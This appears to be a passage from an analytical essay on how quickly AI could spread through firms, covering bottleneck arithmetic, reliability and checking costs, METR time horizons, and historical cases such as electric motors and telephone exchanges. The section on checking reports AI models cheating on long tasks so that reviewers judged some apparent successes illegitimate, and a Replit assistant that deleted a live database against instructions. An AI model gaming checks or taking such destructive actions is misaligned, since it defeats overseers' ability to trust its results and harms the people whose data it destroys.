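An insurance claim might need ten days, eight for gathering information and writing and two for approvals. If AI makes the eight days of work instant, the claim still takes two days, so speeding up that work can make the process at most five times as fast. If AI makes the work ten times as fast, the claim takes 2.8 days, and the process is about 3.6 times as fast.

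| Share of the process that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is ten times as fast | Overall speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | No limit |

Amodei mentioned this law when he explained why Anthropic's progress was gradual. He told Patel that AI was writing 90% of the lines of code at the company, but he guessed that coding models sped up its work overall by only 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. Under the formula, a firm would get a 20% speed-up from making one sixth of its work instant. Writing code was evidently a much smaller part of Anthropic's work than the 90% figure suggests.

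The economist Tyler Cowen expects bottlenecks like these to slow AI's economic effects. According to *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI*, he expected large productivity gains eventually but only modest ones in the next few years. The essay supports his view with the example of railways, which shows that speeding up one part of a process can make the slow parts more valuable. Railways at first increased the number of horses in America, because goods still had to travel between the station and farms or houses.

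The table also supports the missing-piece argument, because the last few per cent of the work can add more speed than everything before them. If AI does its share instantly, raising that share from 50% to 80% lifts the maximum speed-up from 2x to 5x, but raising it from 95% to 99% lifts it from 20x to 100x. The argument works only if a single ability covers those last few per cent. In the insurance example, the last 20% consists of approvals, and an AI that reasoned better wouldn't remove them unless the insurer let it approve claims.

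The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and stay the same. An insurer could approve small claims automatically, run some checks at the same time, or move staff from writing to approvals. Any of these changes might exceed the fivefold limit, but they all require redesigning the work. Unless the AI can do the entire job, a firm must therefore choose between a limited gain and the reorganisation that a drop-in worker was supposed to make unnecessary.

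Such an AI would run into other limits. Restrepo, an economist who sits on an advisory council for Anthropic, models a future economy in which AGI can do all the work that growth depends on. Growth follows the supply of computing power, and wages move towards the cost of the computing needed to reproduce a person's work. The model describes the long run, so it doesn't show how fast an economy would reach that point. In the discussion under *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, Byrnes argued that a shortage of one part wouldn't slow growth for long, because people or AI systems would design around it, though he agreed that growth wouldn't be instant. A commenter answered that chips and electricity could still limit growth, since the slowest factor sets the pace.

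### When AI does the integration

Integration is also a process, so the same formula applies. Suppose a firm needs twelve months to put an AI system to work. Eight are spent on technical tasks such as connecting databases, rewriting old software and testing, and four on contracts, approvals and deciding who will do what. If AI did the technical tasks ten times as fast, the project would take 4.8 months, and it would still take four if AI did them instantly.

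An AI that could integrate itself into firms would ease the shortage of skilled help that arises when many firms want it at once. When people do this work, firms have to wait for a limited number of engineers and consultants who understand both the technology and the business. A commenter on *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* described integration as a certain number of skilled engineer-hours, which a capable AI could supply for itself. Another commenter thought this would cut the transition from decades to somewhere between months and years. The copies of the AI doing this work would still need computing power, leaving less for copies doing other jobs.

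AI can't do all of the remaining four months' work, because some of it is making decisions about the firm. Amodei gave the example of an old program that checks code before release and has to change before a new tool will work. He said the model can rewrite the program, but someone has to tell the model to. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about unwritten knowledge also applies. An AI could interview staff, as a human consultant does, but the staff would still have to find time to answer, and they might not mention what they take for granted.

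### Whether one ability would be enough

If an AI could do everything a good remote employee does, most of these writers could agree that firms would adopt it quickly by historical standards. Even the slow stages Narayanan and Kapoor describe are slow largely because people must build applications, reorganise work and learn what goes wrong. An AI that could do all of this itself would need much less time, though the safety and legal limits they describe would remain. The writers mainly disagree about whether adding one missing ability to today's systems would produce such an AI.

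Byrnes and the commenter who expected a new type of learning algorithm come closest to saying that an AI worker could fit into existing jobs without redesign. They see the human brain as one general design that learns to farm, drive lorries or plan buildings, so a similar algorithm could learn most jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that what looks like a single step may be several. For example, language models can already learn from a handful of examples in a prompt, but only for a limited set of tasks. There may be no single method that makes this work for every task, although people often say that learning from fewer examples is all AI still needs.

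Patel expects a true AGI to spread very fast, but he expects the ability to learn on the job to develop gradually. He thinks companies will release a weak version, which rivals will soon copy, and that reaching the human level may take another five to ten years. He also admits that in 2020 he would have been certain that a model like Google's Gemini 3 could automate half of knowledge work. It couldn't, and he expects people to find still more missing abilities by 2030. That mistake is much like the one made by engineers who thought aeroplanes only needed a lighter motor.

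Amodei is more optimistic. He thinks AI has a good chance of learning on the job within a year or two. He also thinks it may not need to, because a model can read a million tokens of documents, which would take a person days or weeks. For example, he says a new engineer might need six months to understand a firm's code, but a model can read the code before it starts.

Patel replied that few other jobs have such a complete record of what a worker needs to know. A video editor who has worked with him for six months has learned his tastes and those of his audience, much of which was never written down. Amodei expects a future AI to learn this by studying past edits and questioning the staff. If he is right, one further ability might be enough for AI to do a wide range of office jobs, but if Patel is right, the same ability could produce something close to a drop-in programmer and leave most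 other jobs in need of redesign.

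## How reliability and the cost of checking decide what is delegated

Even if Amodei is right that an AI can learn a job from a firm's records and a few questions to the staff, the employer still has to decide whether to let it work alone. A junior accountant may be able to prepare tax returns months before a manager lets one go out unread. Similarly, an AI may be able to do a task long before a firm lets it work unsupervised. A system that succeeds half the time has the ability, but few firms would send out its work unchecked.

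How long the gap lasts depends largely on reliability, meaning how often attempts at a task succeed and how predictable the failures are. It also depends on verification cost, the human time and money spent checking and correcting AI output until it is acceptable.

### How small errors add up

If each of a job's *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, and a single mistake spoils the result, the chance of completing the job correctly is *pⁿ*.

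| Success per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will fail nearly two-thirds of 100-step tasks, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete about nine in ten. Someone who tested single steps would hardly notice this modest improvement, but it could look like a new capability to anyone who saw only finished jobs.

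The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them. Programmers make many mistakes but still finish their work because they notice most of them. If an AI gets 95% of steps right but finds and fixes four out of five of its own errors, its effective success rate per step is 99%, and its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. Mistakes also tend to cluster. An AI that misreads its instructions may get many steps wrong in one job and none in the next, so it completes more jobs than the formula predicts from its average success rate per step.

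### What a firm saves when someone has to check

The cost comparison in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, by Mark Esposito and Liu Zhang, includes what a firm pays for checking as well as for computing. If review and correction take a share *v* of the original working time, even free computing saves at most 1 − *v*.

Suppose an employee paid $40 an hour needs five hours to write a report, which costs the firm $200. If checking and correcting an AI draft takes 60% as long, the firm still pays for three hours of work, or $120. If the computing were free, using the AI would save $80, or 40%. If the computing costs $50, the saving is only $30. Halving the price of computing would then save another $25, while halving the review time would save another $60.

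Review time also affects how many kinds of task are worth handing over. The most a firm will spend on computing for a task is proportional to 1 − *v*, so cutting review from 60% of the original time to 20% has the same effect as halving the price of computing. Esposito and Zhang assume 20% in their simulations, but the real share must vary a lot between tasks. Anyone can judge an ornamental letter at a glance, while checking a translation properly means reading both texts.

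A firm can also choose not to check at all. It makes sense to stop checking when

*(1 − q)L ≤ wc*,

where *q* is the share of tasks the AI gets right, *L* is the extra cost of a failure that nobody catches, *w* is the hourly wage and *c* is the time a check takes. The left side is the expected loss from skipping the check, and the right side is the price of the check.

Suppose a task takes an employee one hour, at $40 an hour. The AI uses $10 of computing to do it. Checking the AI's work takes 36 minutes and always finds a failure, and an employee needs an hour to redo a failed task. A failure that reaches a customer costs another $500.

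| AI success rate | Cheapest method | Staff time per task | Total cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | A person does the task | 60 minutes | $40 |
| 90% | AI does it and a person checks | 42 minutes | $38 |
| 95% | AI does it and a person checks | 39 minutes | $36 |
| 96% | AI works unchecked | About 2 minutes | $32 |
| 99% | AI works unchecked | Under 1 minute | $15 |

As the success rate rises from 80% to 95%, staff time per task falls by about a third, and a rise to 96% removes nearly all of the rest. The cost per task changes much less in that last step, because the firm was already close to the success rate at which the two methods cost the same. But an employee who could handle about 1.5 tasks an hour can now handle 25, so a shortage of skilled reviewers no longer limits how much work the firm gives to AI.

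The jump is even bigger when checking is slow. If a check took 48 minutes, the AI and the checker together would cost at least $42, so the firm would never use AI with a checker. It would not use the AI at all until the success rate reached about 94.4%, and would then hand over the whole task without supervision. Expensive checking can therefore delay a technology for years and then make it spread unusually fast. In work that is hard to check, slow uptake today is weak evidence of what would happen after a capability crossed the threshold.

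The required success rate depends heavily on the damage a mistake can do. With the 36-minute check, adding $50,000 to the cost of a missed failure raises it from 95.2% to 99.95%. Tasks also differ in how much computing they need and how long they take to check, so each task may switch all at once while the total for the economy rises gradually. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* makes this point about computing costs.

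A missing capability could make these switches happen at around the same time if it made one widely used model more reliable at many tasks. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026), an economic stress test of rapid AI adoption, instead represents verification, liability and integration costs as a fixed ceiling, so firms eventually automate at most 80% of the tasks AI could do. Chen assumed this figure, and the ceiling should rise as AI becomes more reliable, because it comes partly from the cost of checking.

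### Half the time and four times out of five

METR's measurements show how far apart the two dates might be. Its best-known figure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI spends working. METR runs each model on a set of mostly software tasks, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

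Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page by a third party, reproduces both figures from METR's data file as it stood on 6 October 2026.

| Model and release date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10 |
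| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 6 |

The ranking of the models depends on the success rate required. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, though the uncertainty ranges for the 80% figures overlap a lot.

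Metavert gives a doubling time of about 129 days for METR's 50% horizons, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar. The 50% horizon is four to ten times as long as the 80% horizon, a gap of two to three and a half doublings, so the best models would reach 80% success on tasks of a given length roughly 9 to 14 months after they reach 50%.

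Many firms would want reliability well above 80% before they stopped checking. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend at higher reliability to be similar. If so, stricter users would wait longer than the 9 to 14 months, but the wait wouldn't keep growing.

The delay may be shorter than these figures suggest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the fitted curve and widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. Counting Claude Opus 4.6 as successful at every task that takes a person less than 15 minutes lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and nearly doubled its 80% horizon to more than 2 hours. The ratio between the two fell from about ten to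 less than five. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

However, a firm that wants to let an AI work unsupervised cares about those easy failures. People who reliably do a day's work rarely botch a five-minute task, so a manager wouldn't know to look for such mistakes.

Long horizons are also poorly measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more among its 228, and METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. The 95% interval for Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. Its 80% horizon is in a range with more tasks, but that interval is still wide, at 1.6 to 6.7 hours.

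Even an accurate time horizon would overstate how much of an office job a firm could hand over. METR compares AI with capable people who are new to the project, and uses tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. An employee who has worked on the same project for years can do more in eight hours than a newcomer can, and much of their work has no score.

A model with a 50% success rate may succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a firm could identify the tasks on which GPT-5 always succeeds, it could delegate those immediately, whatever the average success rate.

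### Knowing which work to check

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) studied how predictable AI failures are. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. GAIA requires web browsing, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where an agent can change bookings and issue refunds.

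The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, introduced technical faults and asked the agents how confident they were. They measured reliability separately from accuracy, so an agent that failed the same task all five times counted as perfectly consistent.

Accuracy rose a lot over the 24 months, but reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and barely any on GAIA. Newer models fail less often, but they are still inconsistent from one run to the next, and their remaining failures are not much easier to anticipate. Most models handled a broken tool well, but a change of wording, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", disrupted them more. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task.

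The results on confidence matter most for how much work checking takes. Newer models are better calibrated, meaning that when they give 80% confidence they are right closer to 80% of the time. But an AI that gave 90% confidence on each of 100 tasks and got 90 right would be perfectly calibrated, and its confidence would not help a reviewer find the ten it got wrong. A reviewer also needs the AI to be less confident about the tasks it fails. On that measure, models generally improved in customer service but not on GAIA, where some of the newest did worse.

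If the AI's confidence identified the ten failures exactly, the reviewer could check 10 tasks instead of 100. In the earlier example, where checking took 60% of the original time, average checking time would fall to 6%. An AI that better recognized its own mistakes could take much less time to check, even if it made just as many.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an assistant that fails one time in ten without warning can still be useful, but that letting the same agent work alone would be unacceptable. They think coding assistants spread widely despite their faults because a programmer reviews the code before it takes effect. The study covers only two sets of tasks, with one set-up for running the agents on each, so the results might differ for other kinds of work.

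Programmers can also check work with unusually little effort, because they can write tests that a computer runs automatically. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined how well such tests substitute for a human reviewer. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program, and merging it into main means accepting it.) SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real problems from open-source software, with tests that check whether a proposed fix works.

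METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and would have accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. Their acceptance rate averaged about 24 percentage points below the test score.

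Some rejections were for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the change broke other code or didn't solve the original problem. The tests rarely failed an acceptable fix. When maintainers looked at attempts that had failed the tests on 27 problems, they found an acceptable fix for only one.

A firm that relied only on such tests would accept a lot of work that its own reviewers would send back. But the AI had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after comments, and METR thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems. The gap may also be smaller now, because the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Human checking is far from perfect too, since the maintainers rejected almost a third of the human work that had previously been accepted.

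### What better AI could speed up

The cost of checking is the obstacle that better AI could reduce most directly. An AI that makes fewer mistakes needs less correction, and a second AI can do some of the checking. Suppose an AI does 1,000 tasks and gets 50 wrong, and an AI checker catches 90% of the failures but wrongly flags 5% of the good work. People then review about 93 tasks instead of 1,000, and five failures go undetected. The rate of undetected failure falls from 5% with no checking to 0.5%, which is more than enough in the earlier example to stop checking every task by hand.

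This works only if the checker can recognise the first AI's mistakes. Two copies of the same model may misread an ambiguous contract in the same way. If the checker caught only half the failures, 25 would get through. Researchers are currently cautious about relying on AI checkers. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to judge whether agents had broken rules, and list the judge's reliability among the study's limitations. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs in which a model may have cheated, and several people then review the flagged runs.

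Cheating makes automatic checking harder because the AI's output passes the test even though the AI hasn't done the work. According to Metavert, METR's May 2026 risk report found that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. METR couldn't produce a dependable time horizon, a measure of how long a task a model can handle, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. As AI takes on longer tasks, checkers will have to get better at spotting cheating to keep up.

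Better AI does less to reduce the harm from an undetected failure. It can make serious failures rarer, and Rabanser and colleagues found that the newest models broke customer-service rules much less often than older ones. The most common violations were wrong charges or refunds. But the researchers exclude these violations from their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a good average. They cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

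A firm can reduce the possible damage by capping refunds, keeping backups or requiring a person to approve anything irreversible. These safeguards can make unsupervised use sensible much earlier, but choosing and building them is part of the integration work described in the previous section. In fields such as medicine and driving, regulators also help decide how much risk is acceptable.

Trust is a separate problem, because a firm acts on what it believes about an AI's reliability. Hospitals that installed Epic's sepsis tool trusted it more than they should have. Trusting an AI too little would slow the spread of a missing capability, though this caution would be reasonable at first because rare failures take a long time to rule out. To be 95% confident that an AI fails less than 4.8% of the time, a firm would need to check about 61 typical tasks and find no failures, which would take about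 37 hours at 36 minutes each. To be equally confident that the failure rate was below 0.1%, it would need to check about 3,000 tasks without finding a failure, which would take about 1,800 hours.

Software has an advantage here because firms using identical copies can pool their experience. A thousand firms could check three tasks each and have the larger sample within a day. But one firm's tasks may differ from another's, and a provider's own tests may be as misleading as Epic's validation was. Each new version of a model also makes some of the old evidence less relevant. If providers replace their models every few months, trust may therefore stay well behind actual reliability, even as the models improve. A customer that stays on an older version can keep using the evidence it has gathered, but it has to wait for the new capability.

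## How long physical inventions took to spread and to pay off

People who bought physical inventions had to learn to trust them and rearrange their work around them, and somebody had to build and install every machine. Whether AI would spread faster depends on how long this took and which part took longest. Economists have measured the total time much better than the time each part took.

### The S-shaped curve

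A graph of a technology's spread often looks like a stretched S. A few people start using it, then use climbs steeply, and the climb flattens as the last hold-outs join. The economist Zvi Griliches established this way of measuring diffusion in 1957, when he studied how American farmers took up hybrid corn seed. He tracked the share of each state's corn land on which farmers planted it. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, give the standard formula, which in simpler notation is

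*Y = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))*.

*Y* is the share of possible users who have adopted by time *t*, *K* is the share who eventually will, *b* sets the speed and *a* sets the date. Half of the eventual users have adopted when *t* = −*a*/*b*, and going from 10% to 90% of them takes about 4.4/*b* years. That is about 9 years if *b* is 0.5 per year and 44 years if *b* is 0.1. Cloud delivery lets almost everyone start earlier, but it affects *b* less, which depends on how quickly people find the technology worth using.

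Economists explain the S-shaped adoption curve in two main ways. People may learn about a technology from those who already use it, so it spreads faster as users multiply. Or potential users may differ, so that the technology is profitable for large firms first and for smaller ones only after it improves or gets cheaper. Both explanations produce a similar curve, so the curve alone can't show whether lack of information or lack of profit slowed adoption.

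The share of adopters, like surveys of AI, leaves out how much each adopter uses the technology. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that the S-curve no longer fits once they include the amount of use.

### Two centuries of adoption lags

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2008), Comin and Hobijn estimated how long 15 major technologies, from steamships to the internet, took to reach 166 countries. The average lag after invention was 47 years and the median was 35. The version published in 2010 puts the average at 45 years. Studies of more technologies found similar lags. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) finds 42 years for 25 technologies, and Fink and colleagues find 41 years for 31.

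These lags cover only the time from an invention to when a country starts using it. Most people in that country may wait much longer, and that longer wait is what most people have in mind when they ask how fast AI will spread.

Comin and Hobijn inferred the starting dates from a model in which use of a technology grows quickly at first and then more slowly, so a country where that growth is still slowing sharply must have started recently. By this method the United States took up steam shipping in 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent. Argentina followed in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. But nearly a third of the 1,278 estimates put adoption more than ten years before the technology was invented, and Comin and Hobijn discarded these.

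Their most useful finding for AI is that adoption lags have been shrinking for two centuries. On average, a technology invented ten years later than another had a lag 4.3 years shorter, and lags shrank at about the same rate before and after 1950. An AI capability would therefore probably spread faster than the electric motor did because it comes later, even if software had no special advantage. A forecaster who expects AI to be exceptional should compare it with this trend instead of the 45-year average.

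The averages that Fink and colleagues calculated show how much the lags vary.

| Technology | Starting date | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Tractors | 1892 | 65 years |
| Solar power | 1954, a silicon cell at Bell Labs | 56 years |
| Electric cars | 1973, a General Motors prototype | 37 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
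| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009, commercial launch in Norway | 2 years |

Lags have fallen, but the newest figures overstate by how much. The lag for 4G starts when customers could first buy it, while the lag for solar power starts with a laboratory device. The 4G data also count everyone who lives within reach of a network, including people who don't use it. The data end in 2023, so they can't include a lag of 40 years for a technology from 2009.

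The sample leaves out inventions that flopped, because Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries adopted widely. Forecasting the spread of an AI capability from these averages therefore assumes that it will succeed. The averages also mix very different countries. For a technology from 1900, the trend Fink and colleagues fitted implies a typical lag of about 23 years in advanced economies and 35 in developing ones.

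### Electric motors in steam-age factories

The electric motor in factories is the standard example of a technology that spread long before it paid off. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts along the ceilings, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Every shaft turned all day, even when only a few machines were running, and a broken engine could stop the whole plant.

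American factories probably first used electric motors in 1883. Early buyers mostly replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the new motors stood in the basement near the old engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill gained access to power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor. In plants that used a lot of power, steam was often still cheaper, because electricity in large amounts was expensive or unavailable.

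Around 1900, electricity supplied about 5% of the power that drove factory machines, according to the economic historian Paul David (1990), and its share took roughly two more decades to reach half. By 1929 it was 78%. According to figures Devine reproduces, manufacturing output per hour of work grew by about 1.1% a year from 1909 to 1919 and 5.6% a year from 1919 to 1929. Output per unit of capital, which had halved over the previous forty years, rose by about 50% in the 1920s.

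The gains from electric motors came late because factories had to be redesigned. Engineers first gave each small group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, and later put a motor on each machine. Machines no longer had to line up under a shaft, so managers could place them in the order the work required. Owners also had less reason to build factories on several floors around an engine, a layout that History News Network describes in its account of David's argument. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the acceleration in productivity growth after the First World War to this new type of factory, which saved capital as well as labour. Managers were also changing other methods, and the economy of the 1920s was unusual, so electric motors were probably not the only cause.

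The length of this delay depends on the starting date. Electricity reached half of factory power around 1920, which was 41 years after Edison's lamp, 37 years after the first factory motor and 24 years after the power line from Niagara Falls opened in 1896. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* counts electricity's spread from the Niagara line, as the first usable product, and AI's from GPT-2, a language model from February 2019. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 instead would cut AI's age roughly in half and make its spread look much faster.

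### Ninety years to replace the telephone operator

The automatic telephone exchange is a closer comparison with AI than the electric motor, because it replaced a person doing a task rather than another source of power. Telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, and Almon Strowger invented a machine to do this in 1889. AT&T, which dominated American telephone service through its regional Bell companies, opened its first automatic exchange in 1919, where callers dialled numbers themselves. Dial service covered 32% of the Bell network by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The last operators to connect local calls by hand, on an island off California, stopped in 1978.

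*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why AT&T took so long to replace telephone operators with mechanical switching. The company was rich, made its own equipment and knew the technology well. It also had strong reasons to automate. By the 1920s it was the largest employer in the United States, more than half its workers were operators, and it was running short of suitable recruits.

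The early delay was partly because the machine wasn't good enough. Trials in the early 1900s produced no real savings, and the machines gave no better service than operators did. AT&T tested automatic equipment almost continuously from 1907, but the equipment took about ten years to match operators on speed and errors. In 1917 the company began recommending it for large cities, where engineers expected it to cut the need for operators by 70% to 80%.

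The rest of the problem was that almost everything else in the business relied on operators. Callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number, but they couldn't enter a name on a dial with only digits. AT&T eventually put letters next to the digits so callers could dial the start of the exchange's name. Operators had also timed calls, written the bills, helped confused callers and passed on emergencies, so AT&T had to find another way to do each of these.

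| What had to change | Type of obstacle | Would AI software face it? |
|---|---|---|
| Switching machines and the capacity to make them | Physical | Only as data centres and chips |
| Wiring, and sometimes whole buildings | Physical | Mostly not |
| A dial telephone for every customer | Physical | Not where users have computers |
| Telephone numbers and directories | Organisational | Only if the AI can't use existing ones |
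| Billing, emergencies and help for callers | Organisational | Only if the AI can't do these as well |
| Customers' habits | Organisational | Less, if they can talk to it normally |
| Jobs, accounts and prices that regulators approved | Organisational | Yes |

Several of these organisational obstacles existed because the switch could do only part of an operator's job. A machine that understood speech could have taken a spoken exchange name, so customers could have kept their old telephones and numbers. A drop-in AI worker would have that advantage. But even with such a machine, AT&T would have had to retrain or dismiss staff and win over the regional managers, who doubted that the machines were reliable or would save money.

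Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why a firm may sensibly refuse to automate just one task. Suppose one central task, such as connecting calls, is part of every activity in a business. Automating a task saves α/2 in each activity, and using the same method for tasks that interact saves β. The cost of each activity is then

- 1 − β if people do everything,
- 1 − α/2 if a machine does only the central task,
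- 1 − α − β if machines do everything.

If α is 0.2 and β is 0.15, these costs are 0.85, 0.90 and 0.65. Automating only the central task raises costs, while automating everything cuts them by almost a quarter, before counting the price of the machines. Such a firm may do nothing for years and then change everything at once. Feigenbaum and Gross found broad changes when cities switched to dial telephones. The number of operators in a city fell by nearly half, with the rest still handling long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, while the number of clerks and mechanics grew.

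After AT&T had worked out how to convert an exchange, it needed almost sixty more years to convert them all. The Depression and the Second World War slowed the work, but Feigenbaum and Gross think they were too short to explain the delay. The larger reason was that switching by hand became very difficult in big cities but remained manageable in small towns, where the savings from automation didn't justify the equipment. An exchange with *Q* subscribers has *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 possible connections, or about a billion for 45,000 subscribers and about 2 million for 2,000. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in their sample had at least some automatic service, compared with 7% of those outside the top 500.

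Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that a competitive industry would have automated faster than AT&T, a regulated monopoly. Regulators let the company earn a return on its capital, which rewarded it for buying machines, and competitors would each have had fewer customers to spread the cost over. In Britain and Australia, where the state ran the telephones, the first automatic exchanges opened in 1912 and the last manual ones closed in 1976 and 1991, respectively.

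### How much of the delay software would remove

None of these studies separates the physical part of the delay from the organisational part, but the AT&T dates allow a rough estimate. About a third of the 89 years passed before the first Bell dial exchange opened, while the company was improving the machine and working out how to run its business with it. For the remaining two thirds, it had a procedure it could repeat from town to town, and the main question was whether a town had enough calls to justify the equipment. The physical part was therefore probably larger. Reorganisation may have taken as little as a decade, counting from the start of continuous testing in 1907, though the machine was still improving during those years.

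The factory case is harder to divide because reorganising the work often meant putting up a new building. Software would remove much of that cost. But motors already supplied about half of factory power before productivity jumped, so installing them was not enough to produce the jump.

Some physical inventions spread fast. Feigenbaum and Gross point to hybrid corn, which farmers adopted quickly where it suited local conditions because they could keep farming much as before, and to vaccines and antibiotics, which doctors could use without changing how they practised. All of these had to be made and shipped, so production and delivery don't always take decades. The long delays came when the equipment was expensive and durable or the work had to change.

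Feigenbaum and Gross borrow a distinction that applies well to AI, between uses that fit into an existing process, such as spotting fraudulent payments, and uses that need a new system, such as a shop that sends customers goods before they order them. For uses that fit into an existing process, AI might spread only a few years faster than hybrid corn, because the corn also spread quickly. Where the work has to change, software would shorten the wait for equipment far more than it would shorten the reorganisation.

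AI may differ most from physical inventions for small users, who often got those inventions last because the equipment wasn't profitable at their scale. If a telephone exchange had been a program that ran on hardware each town already owned, small towns might have had automatic service in the 1920s instead of waiting decades. A small firm that adopts AI avoids most of the equipment cost, but it may still need a lawyer to read the contract and someone to connect the system to its records, and those costs don't shrink in proportion to the firm's size.

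## Which software-era cases resemble an AI unlock

Forecasting how fast AI will spread from the record of past technologies requires choosing which ones to count, a set called the reference class. An insurer makes a similar choice when it prices a new driver's policy from the crash rates of similar drivers. The driver might be 19, live in a village and own an old car, and each of those groups has a different crash rate. An insurer with millions of customers can look up 19-year-old villagers with old cars, but a forecaster has only a few dozen well-studied technologies, and a class narrow enough to resemble AI may have only two or three members.

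The forecast depends largely on which cases we compare AI to. The technologies that Fink and colleagues studied took about four decades on average to reach a country, but the internet took six years and 4G took two. Software has spread at very different speeds, though people who expect AI to spread fast often group it with software because anyone can copy a program at almost no cost. In 2016 Google moved every Chinese-to-English translation in its apps to a new system at once. Engineers published a new standard for internet addresses in the 1990s, but more than half of Google's visitors were still not using it a quarter of a century later.

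How fast software spreads probably depends on who has to change something before it becomes useful. Sometimes the provider makes the change for everyone, and sometimes each person has to start using a new product. In the slowest cases, organisations have to change their own systems and often the way they work.

### Changes the provider makes for everyone

For ten years, Google Translate used software that broke a sentence into words and phrases and translated them largely separately. In September 2016, Le and Schuster announced its replacement, a neural network that takes in the whole sentence, in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*. Bilingual raters found at least 55% fewer errors on several major language pairs. The new system handled every Chinese-to-English translation in the web and mobile apps, about 18 million a day, and users didn't have to install or learn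 anything.

Neural machine translation is about as close to an unlock as software gets, but it was missing more than one part. Early neural translators compressed each sentence into a single internal summary and did badly on long ones. In 2014 researchers solved that with attention, a method that lets the network refer back to every part of the original. Rare words still caused trouble, and the system was far too slow. Schuster (2017), in *Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google*, reports that translating a sentence took ten seconds at first and 0.2 seconds two months later, thanks to better methods and Google's own chips. Someone who followed only translation quality would have thought the technology was ready before it was fast enough to use.

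By November 2016 the new system translated between English and eight other languages, which accounted for more than 35% of all queries, according to Google's *Found in translation*. By August 2017 it covered 97 languages. The team launched in 13.5 months after expecting to need three years. All of this delay was on Google's side.

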